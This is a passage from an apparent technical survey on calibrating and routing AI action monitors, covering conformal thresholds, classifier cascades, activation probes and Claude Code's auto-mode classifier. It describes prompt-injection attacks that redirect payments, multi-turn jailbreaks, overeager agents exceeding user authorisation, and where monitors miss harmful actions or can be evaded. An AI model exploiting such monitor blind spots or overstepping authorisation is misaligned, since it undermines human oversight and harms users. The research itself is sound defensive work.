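A model's activations can contain evidence of an error that its answer and its confidence do not reveal. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) examined false statements that two models both accepted. A classifier trained on one model's activations was as good at detecting these shared errors as one trained on both models' activations, and a standard truth probe was better than either. These were factual statements, and a probe for whether a tool call exceeds the user's permission would need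 its own labelled examples.

An outside model can catch the monitor's confident misses only if it checks the actions that the monitor would allow. A router that calls the outside model only when the monitor is uncertain would miss these errors. The escalating monitor described earlier allowed 98,010 actions, of which 10 were harmful. At a loss of 100 each, those misses cost 1,000. Even a second checker that caught all 10 with no false alarms would be worthwhile only if it cost less than about 0.01 per action, around 1/200 of the cost of a review. A probe that runs on activations the monitor has already computed could plausibly cost that little, but a second large model would often cost more.

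## Setting thresholds with conformal methods

Many uncertainty signals rank a monitor's verdicts usefully, but their values are poorly calibrated. An operator therefore can't set cut-offs at 0.02 and 0.6 and expect the error rates those numbers imply. Conformal methods choose cut-offs from labelled examples. They work with any score, however badly calibrated, and they bound an error rate as long as the examples resemble the actions being monitored. They don't make the score better at separating harmful actions from safe ones, so a monitor with a poor score has to escalate or block many more actions to meet the same bound.

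### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction returns a set of labels that contains the true label with a chosen probability. For the labels "safe" and "harmful", it has four steps:

1. Collect a calibration set of *n* actions with known labels, none of which the monitor saw in training.
2. Give each action a nonconformity score, which measures how badly its true label fits. If the monitor's risk score is *p*, a common choice is *p* for a safe action and 1 − *p* for a harmful one.
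3. Sort the *n* nonconformity scores from smallest to largest. The cut-off is the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is the error target.
4. Try both labels on each new action. The prediction set includes every label whose nonconformity score is at or below the cut-off.

With 99 examples and an error target of 5%, the cut-off is the 95th smallest score. If the new action comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 95% chance of falling at or below the cut-off, in which case the set contains the true label. Conformal researchers call this probability "coverage". "Label coverage" is a better name, because "coverage" could be confused with the share of cases a monitor decides itself.

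With two labels there are four possible sets, and each suggests a route.

| Prediction set | What it means | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Safe only | The action fits known safe actions but not known harmful ones | Allow |
| Harmful only | The action fits known harmful actions but not known safe ones | Block |
| Both | The action fits both groups | Escalate as ambiguous |
| Neither | The action fits neither group | Escalate as unfamiliar |

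The last two rows follow *Classification with Reject Option*, which treats a set with both labels as an ambiguity rejection and an empty set as a novelty rejection.

### Separate cut-offs for harmful and safe actions

Low base rates also make label coverage misleading. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a monitor that labels every action "safe" is correct 99.9% of the time and so meets a 95% coverage target. The calibration set may not reveal this failure, since a random sample of 99 actions would contain no harmful ones about 91% of the time.

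Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Aggregate Risk* that an overall error limit can hide a higher error rate within a group. If the group makes up a share *s* of all cases, an overall limit of α allows an error rate of up to α/*s* within it. They studied attacks in which text from an email or web page changes part of an agent's tool call, such as the account that receives a payment. Fields that set a recipient or account were about 12% of all fields, so an overall limit of 1% would allow errors in about 8% of them. On one benchmark, a method with an overall limit of 10% made errors in 2.9% of all fields but let through every attacked recipient or account.

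Class-wise (Mondrian) conformal prediction avoids this by calibrating each label separately. Suppose an operator has 99 harmful and 99 safe examples and sets a 5% error target for each label.

- For the harmful examples, the 95th smallest value of 1 − *p* is 0.90. The set then includes "harmful" whenever *p* is at least 0.10. Four of the 99 harmful examples scored below that.
- For the safe examples, the 95th smallest value of *p* is 0.30. The set includes "safe" whenever *p* is at most 0.30. Four of the 99 safe examples scored above that.

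The monitor allows actions that score below 0.10, blocks those above 0.30 and escalates those in between. On average, it allows at most 5% of harmful actions and blocks at most 5% of safe ones. Like the best rule for a calibrated score, this rule has two cut-offs, but they come from error targets rather than costs, so they would stay the same if a review became ten times as expensive.

A sharper monitor might produce cut-offs of 0.60 for "harmful" and 0.30 for "safe". Actions that score between them would get neither label, so their prediction sets would be empty. With a single risk score, the actions in the middle band therefore either all get both labels or all get neither. An empty set here means only that the monitor could meet lower error targets, not that the action is unfamiliar. Lowering the targets would close the gap.

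An empty set can indicate unfamiliarity only if the nonconformity score uses information that the risk score doesn't provide. In one experiment, *Classification with Reject Option* uses the distance to the nearest example with the same label. With this score, an action far from every known example gets neither label, and one close to both groups gets both, which distinguishes the two reasons for escalating.

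### What label coverage leaves open

A monitor can meet a 95% target for catching harmful actions overall while catching some kinds less often. If encoded scripts make up 5% of harmful actions, it could miss all of them and still meet the target. The operator could calibrate a separate threshold for encoded scripts, but would need enough harmful examples to set it.

The target is also an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, and any one set of 99 harmful examples can be unrepresentative. With the 95th smallest score as the cut-off, there is about a 9% chance that the monitor's true miss rate is above 8%.

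Nor does label coverage give the error rate among the actions a monitor decides itself. A set with both labels is always right and an empty set is always wrong, so *Classification with Reject Option* derives

error rate among single-label sets = (ε − share of empty sets) / share of single-label sets.

Suppose ε is 5% and a monitor returns 10 empty sets and 600 single labels for 1,000 actions. The estimated error rate among the single labels is (50 − 10)/600, or 6.7%. An operator can calculate this without labelling any of the 1,000 actions. However, the estimate combines misses with false alarms, so it mostly reflects the monitor's performance on safe actions, which are more common.

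The error rate can be far higher among blocked actions alone. If one in 1,000 actions is harmful, a monitor that blocks 5% of safe actions blocks 4,995 of them in every 100,000 actions. If it also blocks 60 of the 100 harmful ones, 98.8% of its blocks are false alarms. Safe examples are easy to collect, so the operator can set a much stricter target for them. With 9,999 safe examples and a target of 0.1%, the monitor would block about 100 safe actions instead of 4,995. However, the stricter target would raise the upper cut-off and send more actions to review.

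### Bounding a chosen error rate

Conformal risk control extends the method from label coverage to other kinds of error. The operator defines a loss between 0 and 1 for each case, such as 1 for a harmful action that the monitor allows and 0 for one it doesn't. The loss must never fall as the rule becomes more permissive. The method then picks the most permissive threshold for which

(total loss on the calibration set + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ ε.

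The added 1 is the largest possible loss on the next case. With 99 harmful examples and a 5% target, the rule permits four misses, so it gives the same cut-off as class-wise conformal prediction. Its advantage comes when losses vary in size. For example, an operator could count an unauthorised payment of $10,000 as 1 and one of $1,000 as 0.1, and bound the average loss. *CORA* (2026) uses conformal risk control to limit how often a phone agent carries out harmful steps, and met its target on held-out tests. Rahman and colleagues point out that *CORA* sets one limit for whole actions, so errors in rare but dangerous parts of an action could still be common.

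Some error rates both rise and fall as the threshold moves in one direction. In the risk-coverage table for ten verdicts, selective risk rose to 25%, fell to 12.5% and rose again as the monitor decided more cases. Learn-then-Test, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed, can handle such rates. For each candidate threshold, it uses the calibration data to test the hypothesis that the error rate is above the limit, and it keeps only the thresholds for which it rejects that hypothesis. The operator chooses δ, the highest acceptable probability of keeping a threshold whose error rate is above the limit.

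This guarantee is stronger than conformal risk control's because it holds for all but a fraction δ of calibration sets, not just on average across them. It also permits fewer errors. With 99 harmful calibration examples, a 5% limit and 95% confidence, the monitor can miss only one of the examples, whereas conformal risk control would allow four misses.

Testing more thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) corrects for this by dividing δ by the number of thresholds. With 100 thresholds, certifying a 1% error rate at 95% confidence takes at least 757 error-free examples, compared with 299 for one threshold. The paper's proof depends on this division, but its printed algorithm leaves it out, so an operator who copied the algorithm would lose the guarantee. If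 no threshold passes, the method reports that the target is unattainable.

### How many harmful examples a target requires

With 52 harmful examples, the lowest miss rate that class-wise conformal prediction can usefully target is 1/53, or about 1.9%. At that target, the cut-off is the score of the harmful example that looked safest, so the monitor misses none of the 52. For any lower target, the cut-off would be the 53rd smallest of 52 scores, which does not exist. The method must then include "harmful" in every set, so the monitor can never allow an action without review.

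The 1.9% is an average over possible calibration sets. An upper limit that holds with 95% confidence is the miss rate that would leave a 5% chance of seeing no misses in 52 examples. Solving (1 − *r*)^52 = 0.05 gives *r* = 5.6%. Both figures describe the same threshold and differ only because one is an average and the other is a 95% confidence limit.

| Target miss rate | Harmful examples for an average guarantee | Harmful examples for 95% confidence |
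|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 2% | 49 | 149 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

These are minimums, since they allow no misses among the examples. At a base rate of one in 1,000, an operator would have to label about 299,000 actions from ordinary use to find 299 harmful ones. Labelling only the actions the monitor flags wouldn't work, because that would leave out the harmful actions it misses.

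Rahman and colleagues had this problem with real tool calls. They had between 145 and 531 calibration fields per model for recipients and accounts, enough for a 1% target. For passwords and other credentials, they had between 0 and 22 per model, and pooling all six models gave only about 91, which supports a limit of about 3% at 95% confidence. They therefore combined credentials with recipients and commands. The 1% limit holds for the combined group but, by their α/*s* formula, not for credentials alone.

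### Guarantees for model judges

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) is the main early application of these methods to language models that judge other models' work. Its judges choose the better of two texts, and the system aims to agree with the majority of human annotators at a chosen rate. A cheap model judges first, a stronger one takes over if the first isn't confident enough, and the system abstains if no judge is confident enough.

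The method starts each confidence threshold near 1 and computes an upper bound on the disagreement rate among the judgments that threshold would accept. It then lowers the threshold step by step and keeps the last value before the bound first exceeds the target. Because the order is fixed and the search ends at the first failure, the method does not need to divide δ by the number of thresholds.

Jung and colleagues tested the method on summaries, using 500 calibration examples and 1,000 random splits of the data. The target was 90% agreement with humans, and δ was 10%, so at least 90% of the splits should meet the target.

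| Method | Share of cases judged | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, trusted when its confidence is at least 90% | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, threshold that just met the target on the calibration set | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade with the upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The third row matters most for an operator. A threshold that just met the target on 500 examples missed it on new cases about half the time. Allowing for sampling error almost doubled the success rate, while the share of cases judged fell by only two percentage points. The comparison isn't exact, because the last row also uses two cheaper models.

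The number of cases a judge can decide depends on the quality of its confidence estimates. Jung and colleagues prompted the judge several times, each time with examples of a different annotator's preferences, and averaged its answers. On one dataset, this reduced GPT-4's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.217 to 0.095. Human annotators agreed less often on the cases where the system abstained (81.5%) than on those it judged (90.2%), so some of the abstentions reflect differences of opinion among people.

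Later work has extended the approach. *SCOPE* (2026) also bounds the error rate among accepted comparisons. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a judge that tries a second evaluation mode on uncertain cases before abstaining. This judge decides more cases than one with a single mode, and its observed error rate stayed within the target in every configuration tested.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, consider judges that choose among 5 to 20 answers. With so many options, higher confidence is a much less reliable sign of agreement with humans. Their method first uses conformal prediction to make a shortlist, then picks one answer from it or abstains. If the shortlist contains the best answer with 95% probability and the pick from it is right 90% of the time, the combined guarantee is 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%. The guarantee also requires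 that the shortlist not get worse as the judge's confidence rises, which their experiments support but conformal theory doesn't ensure. A monitor that chooses among many categories of harm might need a shortlist, but one that only separates safe from harmful actions doesn't.

An operator can't apply these guarantees directly to an action monitor because they bound the error rate among accepted verdicts. Harmful actions are rare, so a monitor could miss most of them and still keep that rate low. Comparisons of two texts don't have this base-rate problem because neither answer is rare. For a monitor, the operator should run the same tests on harmful examples alone, so that they bound the miss rate.

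### Conversations and agent runs

*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) calibrates its threshold only on malicious conversations, each labeled with the turn at which the model first gives an unsafe answer. The system watches a conversation in which a user may be trying to get a model to produce forbidden content over several turns. It updates a score after each turn and ends the conversation when the score crosses the threshold. The calibration guarantees that the system stops a chosen share of malicious conversations before the user sees an unsafe answer.

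The researchers had one model attack another using 13 strategies on 10 topics, and also used prompts written by human attackers. The guarantee held in all 78 combinations of dataset, classifier and setting, apart from small dips consistent with chance. On one dataset it also held with only 15 malicious conversations, although 15 examples can't support a target below 1/16, or 6.25%. The next table shows the share of attacks that succeeded with the threshold set so that 5% of harmless conversations were ended. In these tests, the attacked models had instructions to comply readily.

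| Attacks | Conf-Guard | Best existing classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Automated, GPT models | 3.4% | 3.8% |
| Automated, Gemini models | 12.5% | 13.0% |
| Written by people | 47.2% | 56.2% |

Nearly half of the human-written attacks got through. The system could still guarantee stopping 95% of them, but only by ending many more harmless conversations.

Conf-Guard also provides evidence that a second signal helps. One version used only a classifier's probability that a turn was malicious. Others also used the turn's distance from known harmless turns, and they consistently ended fewer harmless conversations for the same guarantee. Some of these versions added the two numbers and applied one threshold, so the router didn't have to treat the second signal separately.

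In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tested whether one threshold is enough for output that unfolds step by step. Their monitor reads a safety signal from another model after each step and raises an alarm the first time the signal falls below a fixed threshold. To limit false alarms, they set the threshold with either conformal risk control or a high-probability bound. They compared this monitor with sequential statistical tests that require estimating the signal's distribution at every step.

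On maths problems, the single threshold caught somewhat fewer wrong solutions than the sequential tests but raised the alarm much earlier, after about half the steps. For an agent, an earlier alarm leaves fewer harmful actions to undo. The quality of the signal made a large difference. A verifier trained to spot harmful text token by token caught nearly all the harmful output in one dataset, while Llama Guard caught less than 80% in another. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the maths verifier with the solving model's own token probabilities, the share of errors caught fell from over 90% to about 50% at a false alarm rate near 30%.

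The target false alarm rates in that last comparison ran from 5% to 50%. Even 5% is high for an action monitor. If one run in 1,000 is harmful, a 5% rate produces about 50 false alarms for every harmful run. These results therefore don't show how well a single threshold works at the much lower rates an operator would need. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), which examines monitors that read agents' activations, cites earlier work in which a score that ranked runs well still gave poor first alerts at low false alarm rates.

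Both Conf-Guard and Schirmer and colleagues calibrate on whole sequences rather than single steps. This matters for agents because a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of safe actions, with independent errors, will raise at least one false alarm in 92% of harmless runs of 50 actions. To limit false alarms per run, an operator can take the highest risk score from each harmless calibration run and set the threshold from those scores.

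### When the examples no longer match

These guarantees all assume exchangeability, meaning that the calibration examples and the new case would be equally likely in any order. Independent draws from one unchanging source are exchangeable, but actions within a run are not, because each one depends on what happened before. *Conf-Guard* needs only whole conversations to be exchangeable, so its guarantee holds even if an attacker changes tactics between turns. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to robots, notes that its verifier's inputs depend on earlier decisions and so aren't independent.

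Deployment can break exchangeability. Users may give the agent new kinds of tasks or connect it to new tools. The developer may replace the model behind the agent, and the new model may write different commands for the same job. The monitor also changes the mix of actions it scores, because an agent often tries another approach after the monitor blocks one. An adversary can look for harmful actions that the monitor scores as safe, so the next attack won't resemble a random draw from past ones.

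A class-wise guarantee still holds when only the base rate changes. If harmful actions become ten times rarer but otherwise look the same, the miss rate stays the same, whereas a calibrated probability would become wrong. The guarantee loses this advantage if its limit applies to harmful and safe cases together. The main limit in Rahman and colleagues' study covers all recipient and account fields, whether or not an attacker targeted them. In their benchmarks, attackers targeted 85–94% of these fields. If attackers targeted only one in 1,000, every attack could succeed and the error rate would still be 0.1%, within a 1% limit. The paper also gives a version of the limit that covers only attacked fields.

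For other changes, the standard bound on the error rate is the error target plus the total variation distance between the old and new sources. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to the same event. With a 2% target and a distance of 0.1, the error rate could be as high as 12%. An operator rarely knows this distance, so the bound is mainly a reason to recalibrate.

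The effect of such changes varied widely in experiments. Jung and colleagues calibrated on texts from one group of models and tested on texts from another, and the method still met its agreement target in more than 90% of splits. When *Conf-Guard* faced attack strategies missing from its calibration set, the guarantee held in most cases but not all. Rahman and colleagues set a separate threshold for each kind of field and stayed within a 2% limit in all 24 tests on unfamiliar sets of tools.

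Rahman and colleagues' detector mainly looks for fields that copy text from an untrusted source. In a harder test, they simulated attackers who get their value into a field without it appearing word for word in that text. A comparison method with one fixed threshold then allowed an attacker's value in 4.8% of all recipient and account fields on average, and in 60% in the worst case. Using new labels to recalibrate the thresholds for each kind of field restored the guarantee and brought the rate back to 0.04%. However, the monitor was no longer usable, because its score was almost uninformative and the system blocked or changed 84% of harmless fields.

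### Adjusting thresholds during use

Another option is to keep adjusting the thresholds as results come in. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses one such method, conformal decision theory, which controls long-run risk without assumptions about where the cases come from. Kiyani and colleagues developed an algorithm called Selective Strong Verification for a check that takes few resources, backed by one that takes many. They designed it for checking a model's answers, but it also applies to a monitor that can send actions to a reviewer.

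The algorithm escalates every action that scores between two cut-offs to a reviewer. It allows actions below the lower cut-off and blocks those above the upper one, except that it sends each of these confident cases to the reviewer with a small probability *q*. Without these random checks, if the monitor began to allow nearly everything, nobody would review the allowed actions and find the harmful ones it had missed.

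The cut-offs move only after a review. Suppose that the target miss rate α is 5%, *q* is 5% and the step size η is 0.01. When a random check finds a harmful action that the monitor would have allowed, the lower cut-off falls by

η(1 − α)/*q* = 0.01 × 0.95/0.05 = 0.19.

The algorithm checks only one in 20 of the actions it would allow, so it divides by *q* to count each detected miss as 20. When a review inside the band finds a harmful action, the escalation was correct and the monitor can be slightly more permissive, so the lower cut-off rises by ηα, or 0.0005. Safe actions move the upper cut-off in a similar way.

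The theorem bounds the share of all harmful actions so far that the monitor allowed without a check, and the share of all safe actions so far that it blocked without one. With probability at least 1 − δ over the algorithm's own random choices, each share is at most its target plus a margin, whatever actions arrive and however poor the monitor is. An action counts as harmful if the reviewer would judge it harmful, so the bound doesn't cover the reviewer's mistakes. The bound also doesn't apply separately to each kind of action. The algorithm uses only the score, and Kiyani and colleagues leave context-dependent thresholds to future work.

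For *N* harmful actions, the margin on the miss rate is

(1 + 2η/*q*)/(η*N*) + √(2 ln(4/δ)/(*Nq*)) + ln(4/δ)/(3*Nq*).

With the values above and a δ of 5%, the margin is over 100 percentage points after 100 harmful actions, so the theorem guarantees nothing. After 10,000 harmful actions, the margin is still about 15 points. At a base rate of one in 1,000, it would take 10 million actions to observe that many harmful ones.

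The algorithm did much better in experiments than this worst case suggests, though errors were common on the tasks tested. With both targets at 15%, the error rates settled near 15% on maths problems and Sudoku puzzles. Always using the stronger check solved 44.2% of the Sudoku puzzles with 5.32 checks per puzzle, while using only the weaker check solved 33.6%. With both targets at 1%, the algorithm solved 43.1% with 2.87 checks per puzzle.

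When harm is rare, random checks take many reviews to find each miss. The escalating monitor described earlier allowed 98,010 of 100,000 actions, including 10 harmful ones. Randomly checking 5% of the allowed actions would add about 4,900 reviews to the 1,850 it already triggers, and would find one miss per 200,000 actions on average. At a loss of 2 per review, the added checks would add a loss of about 9,800 per 100,000 actions, nearly ten times the loss from the 10 misses. Lowering *q* to 0.5% would reduce the added loss to about 980, but the checks would then find only one miss per 2 million actions on average.

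## Passing uncertain cases to a stronger automated checker

A second automated check usually costs less than a human review, so a system can use it more often. In the running example, a review adds a loss of 2 and the review band runs from 0.02 to 0.6. If an automated check added a loss of 0.5 and was always right, the band would widen to run from 0.005 to 0.9. But real automated checkers make mistakes, and a second checker often has the same information as the first. Which actions to send on therefore depends on what the second checker is good at as well as the first checker's score.

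Existing systems send the second checker everything the first checker flags, the cases in an uncertain middle range, or the cases where the second checker is likely to improve the decision. The table applies these three rules to five invented actions, with a flagging threshold of 0.005 and a middle range of 0.005 to 0.9.

| Action | First score | Send everything flagged | Send the uncertain middle | Send where a check should help |
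|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file edit | 0.001 | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Encoded script | 0.3 | Send | Send | Send |
| Restart of an unreliable server | 0.3 | Send | Send | Block, because no check can predict the result |
| Deletion of a live customer database | 0.95 | Send | Block | Block, because a check costs more than it saves |
| Payment to an address with one letter changed | 0.001 | Allow | Allow | Send, if past results show that the first checker misses these |

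### Sending on everything the first stage flags

Claude Code's auto mode uses the first of these rules. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, simple rules allow actions such as reading files, searching code and editing files inside the project. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a two-stage classifier. In the first stage, a model instructed to err on the side of blocking outputs a single token that indicates whether to block the action. If the token indicates no, the action runs. Otherwise, the model processes the same input again and reasons step by step before deciding.

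Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's commentary or the tools' results. Their inputs differ only in the final instruction, so the second stage can reuse most of the first stage's computation.

| Test set | Measure | Stage one alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
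| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one where the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode blocks an action only if both stages flag it. Stage one flags 93.4% of overeager actions and the full pipeline blocks 83%, so stage two catches 83/93.4, or about 89%, of those that reach it. By the same calculation, stage two catches 96% of the synthetic leaks that reach it. It also clears about 95% of stage one's false alarms.

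Stage two checks only the actions that stage one flags, so the pipeline would miss 6.6% of overeager actions even if stage two were perfect. Stage two currently accounts for more of the misses. The pipeline misses 17% of overeager actions in total, and 10.4 percentage points of that come from actions that stage one flagged and stage two then allowed. These figures are imprecise because the test set contains only 52 overeager actions. The pipeline missed about nine of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30% for the miss rate.

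Stage two is still worthwhile at the losses used in the running example. Suppose 100 of 100,000 actions are harmful and the error rates on overeager actions apply to all 100. Stage one alone would miss 6.6 harmful actions and block about 8,490 safe ones, for a total loss of about 43,100. Both stages together would miss 17 and block about 400 safe ones, for a total loss of about 3,700 plus the loss from running about 8,600 stage-two checks. Stage two reduces the total loss if each check adds less than about 4.6. If the loss from a miss were more than about 3,900 instead of 100, the additional misses would outweigh the benefit of blocking fewer safe actions, even if the checks added no loss. The operator would then do better to block everything that stage one flags.

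A system that follows this rule rechecks even actions that look almost certainly harmful. The cost rule does nearly the same when the loss per check is very small. At a loss of 0.05 per check, its upper cut-off would be 0.99.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had consented to. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent might overwrite the branch's history on the server. The classifier identifies this as destructive but treats the user's request as permission. Anthropic tried changing the prompt to fix this but found no change that helped more than it hurt.

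### Sending on the uncertain middle

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, send on the cases where a cheap probe is least certain. The probe reads the activations of Llama-3.3-70B while that model handles a conversation, and estimates whether the conversation is high-stakes, meaning that it could lead to significant harm. Running the probe takes about a millionth of the computation of a medium-sized language model that does the same job. The cascade has four steps:

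1. Score every case with the probe.
2. Rank the cases by score and select the *k*% closest to the median. If *k* is 20, these are the cases between the 40th and 60th percentiles.
3. Have a language model score the selected cases.
4. Average the two scores for the selected cases, and keep the probe's score for the rest.

The researchers measured uncertainty by how close a score was to the median rather than to 0.5, because the probe's scores were mostly too low. They also tried sending the cases with the highest or lowest scores to the language model, and tried using the larger of the two scores or only the language model's as the final score. Sending the cases closest to the median and averaging the two scores worked most consistently.

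On six datasets, a cascade that used a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters for only 40% of cases did about as well as that model alone. A fine-tuned model with 1 billion parameters was worse than the probe, yet the two together were better than either, which suggests that they made different mistakes. But adding the same small model to the probe made the results much worse when the model was prompted instead of fine-tuned. With the strongest language model, the cascade came close to the model's performance with a fraction of the compute but didn't exceed it.

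These results depend heavily on the researchers having balanced each dataset so that half of the cases were high-stakes. With a good probe, the median then falls at the boundary between high-stakes and low-stakes cases. If only one action in 1,000 is harmful, the median action is safe. If a probe ranked every harmful action among the riskiest 5%, the cascade would send none of them to the stronger checker unless *k* was above 90, because the middle 90% of cases ends at the 95th percentile. McKenzie and colleagues say they would not recommend this selection method for a deployed system.

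A band defined by scores avoids this problem because it doesn't move with the mix of cases. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses a band centred on 0.5. Its classifier starts with a weighted sum of the activations and adds terms for combinations of neurons only while the estimated probability of harm stays between a threshold τ and 1 − τ. This cascade performed about as well as the full classifier while using, on average, only slightly more parameters than the weighted sum alone. But a symmetric band that includes actions with a 0.5% chance of harm has to extend to 99.5%.

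### Fitting the band to the costs

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that Google DeepMind built for Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe on Gemini's activations accepts prompts that score below a lower threshold and flags those that score above an upper one. A second language model decides on the prompts in between.

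The researchers chose the thresholds on validation data by minimising a weighted average of error rates. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on legitimate security questions. An extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counted ten times as much as an extra point of misses. In the running example it would count about 50 times as much, because a false alarm is a twentieth as bad as a miss but there are 999 safe actions for every harmful one.

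On the test data, the probe alone had a weighted error of 2.64% and Gemini 2.5 Flash alone had 2.04%. A cascade that called the language model for about 8% of prompts had a lower error than either, but sending it more prompts than the best share raised the error. The error bars were wide and mostly overlapped, so there is much stronger evidence that the cascade costs far less than Flash alone at similar accuracy than that it is more accurate, for which the evidence is weak. The inputs were users' prompts, so the results don't show how well the method works on agents' actions.

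*Optimally Combining Probe Monitors and Black Box Monitors* describes how to find the band that gets as many harmful outputs as possible audited within a fixed budget. An audit could be a human review or another intervention. The budget limits average spending on harmless outputs, because nearly all outputs are harmless. In the worked example, the budget is 1 per harmless output, a call to the second monitor costs 1, an audit costs 20 and the probe costs almost nothing.

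The method tries many bands and calculates how much of the budget remains for audits after the second monitor runs. In the example, the best band sends 19.6% of harmless outputs to the second monitor. That leaves 0.804 per output, enough to audit about 4% of the harmless ones.

The method then audits the outputs with the highest likelihood ratios. An output's likelihood ratio is how many times more likely its observed scores are if it is harmful than if it is harmless. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this choice catches the most harmful outputs for a given false alarm rate. In the example, the system audits 93.7% of harmful outputs. Outputs that score above the band can go straight to an audit, and those below it get no further check.

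The ratios depend on estimates from a sample that may not match the outputs the monitors score later. With the original estimates, an output with higher suspicion scores could also go unaudited while a less suspicious one was audited. Smoothing the estimates more heavily removed this anomaly and reduced the share of harmful outputs audited only from 93.79% to 93.19%.

This method combines two of the routing rules. It sends outputs with mid-range probe scores to the second monitor, and it sets that range based on how much the second monitor improves the result. It still treats outputs with the same probe score alike, so it would send both the encoded script and the server restart.

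### Counting moments of hesitation

The first checker can sometimes give more information about uncertainty than its final score alone. In *D²-Monitor*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) study diffusion language models, which fill in a masked text over many steps instead of writing one token after another. A simple probe scores the model's activations at every step. A step counts as a hesitation if its score is close to the probe's decision boundary. If the number of hesitations exceeds a threshold, the system sends the case to a more complex probe.

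Suppose the probe is near its boundary in one of 32 steps for one prompt and in 20 of 32 for another. The two prompts could get the same final score, but counting these hesitations would distinguish them. In the researchers' tests, the simple probe's F1 score was about 30 percentage points lower on prompts with the most hesitations than on those with the fewest.

The researchers also compared hesitation with the entropy and confidence of the language model's own predictions. They used each signal to choose half of the prompts in one dataset to pass to the complex probe, then measured how much more accurate it was on those prompts than the simple probe. The advantage was 12 to 14 percentage points with hesitation and about 7 with the other signals. In this experiment, the complex probe helped most on the prompts where the simple probe was least certain.

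Some of that success comes from training the second checker, the complex probe, only on cases with hesitations. On one model, averaged over two datasets, routing alone raised F1 by about 1 percentage point, this training alone raised it by 0.5 to 1, and the two together raised it by more than 2. An operator could similarly train a second action monitor on the actions that the first one is uncertain about. However, if the simple probe is confidently wrong at every step, the hesitation count is zero and the complex probe never checks the error. Liu and colleagues tested their method on prompts, not on agents' actions.

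### Sending on cases where the second checker should help

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, argue that uncertainty is a poor guide to escalation because it ignores whether the second checker, which they call the expert, would do any better. They define the delegation value of a case *x* with true label *y* as

*v*(*x*, *y*) = P_expert(*y* | *x*) − P_probe(*y* | *x*).

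The gain from replacing the first probe's score with the expert's is the probability the expert gives to the correct label minus the probability the first probe gives it. If the gain is negative, the replacement makes the result worse.

The true label of a new case is unknown, so the researchers train a second probe to predict the delegation value from the same activations. They train it on cases that have known labels and that both the first probe and the expert have scored. In use, the system calls the expert only if the predicted value exceeds a threshold, and the expert's score then replaces the first probe's.

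Pona and colleagues give two examples of how routing by uncertainty can fail. Both come from batches of 128 cases, where the budget allowed expert calls for a fifth of each batch, about 25 cases.

In one example, a medical assistant receives a report on a wrist scan, which is correctly labeled low-stakes. The first probe's score for high-stakes is 0.051, so it gives the correct label 0.949. The expert gives the correct label almost nothing, so the delegation value is about −0.95. The case is the 24th closest to the median score, so the method of McKenzie and colleagues would send it to the expert. The delegation probe predicts a value of −0.66, so the first probe's correct verdict is kept.

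In the other example, a user asks how to damage someone's car and the chatbot explains how to puncture a tyre. The correct label is high-stakes. The expert gives that label a probability near 1 and the first probe gives it a probability near 0, so the delegation value is about +1. This case was only the 100th closest to the median, so routing by uncertainty would leave the error in place. The delegation probe's prediction was above the threshold of 0.39, so the system called the expert.

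The researchers then compared their full method with McKenzie and colleagues' method on four datasets. They used a strong expert with 27 billion parameters and a weak one with 1 billion. The weak expert was less accurate overall than the first probe. The table shows the improvement when each method could send at most 35% of cases to the expert.

| Expert | Gain in AUROC | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
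| Strong | 4.0 points | 2.8 points |
| Weak | 4.4 points | 6.6 points |

One method also replaces the probe's score, while the other averages scores. When Pona and colleagues repeated the comparison with both methods combining scores the same way, routing by delegation value still did better at low and moderate budgets.

With the weak expert, much of the benefit came from calling it less often. When the budget allowed calls on 80% of cases, the older method used the full budget, while the new one called the expert on about 35% of cases and was more accurate. The weak expert was worse than the probe on average in all four datasets, but calling it on the cases the delegation probe selected helped on average in each one.

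The delegation probe's predictions were far from perfect, with a rank correlation with the true delegation values of 0.33 for the strong expert and 0.57 for the weak one. Some of the probe's advantage may come from recognising the type of input. With the strong expert and a 20% budget, it sent on 31.8% of the cases in a dataset of harmful conversations and 7.5% of those in a dataset of tool use, while routing by uncertainty sent on 11.4% and 35.3%. The expert helped more on the harmful conversations, so recognising them would improve the routing even without distinguishing between individual cases.

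### Guaranteeing the cascade's accuracy

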